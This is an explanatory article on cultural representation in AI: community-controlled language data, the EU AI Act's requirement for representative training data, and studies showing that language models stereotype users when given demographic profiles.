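E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, calls scraping language from the web the "original sin" of many AI tools, according to ABC News. The organisation's platform lets communities share recordings and texts on their own terms. It argues that this respects consent and can also improve quality, because communities that choose what to share can offer material that the web lacks.

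Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that its community contributed, and it has refused to hand the data to large technology companies. Under its licence, it looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from, who are supposed to receive the benefits. The broadcaster fears that a foreign company will take the language for free and sell it back to its speakers, who were once punished in school for using it.

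The Gates coalition's joint statement supports local ownership, but it also calls for data that nobody owns privately to be open to every developer. These commitments can conflict, because an open licence generally can't stop a wealthy company from using the recordings or require it to pay. CODI, however, argues for openness so that small organisations and language communities can build on what others create. Restricting access to a dataset may protect its contributors but also prevent a student in the same town from making anything with it.

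A licence that is free for local groups but not for large companies could meet both concerns. Contributors can also be paid directly. Karya, an Indian organisation that has joined the coalition, pays people to record speech in their own languages and promises them a further share if it sells the data again. Payment doesn't settle every question of ownership, though, because some material, such as a prayer or a clan's history, may not be the speaker's alone to sell.

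### What European law requires

Most of these remedies are voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes representative data a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, mark exams, assess people's credit or help decide who receives public benefits. Some uses by police, courts and border officials also count, as does AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it for advice. Its developer has to publish a summary of the training data, but the data doesn't have to resemble the world's population.

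The Act sensibly says the data should represent the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and it requires developers to consider the place and setting. A company that sells a tool for screening applicants in Spain can't defend its data by showing that the data perfectly represents the population of the United States.

"Sufficiently" is harder to interpret, because the law sets no minimum representation ratio, number of examples or largest acceptable performance gap, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. This vagueness has an advantage, because a fixed ratio could force a developer to collect data in proportion to each group's size when a small group needs more than its share. But until those standards are settled, companies that take very different amounts of care could all claim to comply.

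Developers can't check for a gap between ethnic groups without data on people's ethnicity, and European privacy law tightly restricts such data. The EU's AI Act therefore lets them process sensitive personal information to detect and correct bias, if they have no other effective way to do so and apply strict safeguards.

Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as toys from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Delays to the technical standards were one reason. It is too early to say whether the duty will narrow any gap.

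### Is adapting to a culture just stereotyping?

The main objection to many of these remedies is that they treat people as examples of a group. If a woman called Priya, who grew up in Leeds, asks a chatbot what to cook for friends and it suggests only curries, it has inferred her tastes from her name. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises research in which models linked names to particular cultures, with pronounced biases towards a few, including those of Korea, India and Russia.

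Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested how a model's answers for individual people change when it receives a profile of them. They had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions for each of 1,000 real respondents. The models received either no information about the person, a profile with details such as age, education and occupation, or a conversation with a simulated user who fitted the profile.

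The researchers measured how well the model's answers correlated with the person's own. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's group. Other members of the group were closer about half the time, so a higher figure for the model suggests that it makes people seem more typical of their group than they are.

| Model | Correlation: no information | Correlation: profile | Correlation: career conversation | Pulled to group: profile | Pulled to group: conversation |
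|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 55.3% | 43.8% |

Profiles improved the correlation for five of the seven models, including these four, but GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029. The profiles also pulled about four in five people towards their group. Zhong and colleagues call this alignment by stereotyping.

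The pull is weaker evidence against the model than its name suggests. If a forecaster knows only that a person is a 45-year-old graduate, the best guess is what such people typically say, and that guess will be closer to the group's typical answers than most members' own answers are. Even an ideal forecaster would therefore score well above 50%. The result shows that a demographic profile reveals little about an individual. The pull becomes a fault in the model if the model treats the guess as knowledge, or keeps to it after the person has said something different.

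Zhong and colleagues also suggest that conversations preserve more of a person's individuality than profiles do. With conversations, GPT-5.1's pull towards the group fell sharply, but its answers were less like the person's own than when it had no information about that person. This may be because the conversations were artificial. Another model wrote them from the same profiles, and they contained little of what the real respondents thought. In 80 real conversations, the pull weakened for three of the four models tested.

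Adapting to a profile can harm people in other ways. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personalised models left out useful options, and that the options they left out depended on the kind of user. Users can't tell what is missing because they never see those options. When Occhipinti and colleagues gave already trained models a rater's demographic profile, the models matched women and Black and Asian people slightly less well.

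However, a chatbot that ignores where people live still relies on assumptions. To estimate the cost of a wedding, it has to assume some kind of wedding, as the Egyptian example in Cohere's survey showed. In practice, treating everyone alike often means treating everyone as an American. Some adaptation is also useful. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers who suppress a model's tendency to adjust to a user's age may also remove the protection it gives to children.

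The better reply to the objection is to change what the model adapts to. *HiCAP* (2026), which describes a method for adapting dialogue to culture and personality, recommends treating cultural traits as probabilities rather than fixed facts and giving users explicit control. A chatbot can use the tax law of the country where a person says they live without assuming anything about their religion. It can ask what kind of wedding someone has in mind if it needs to know.
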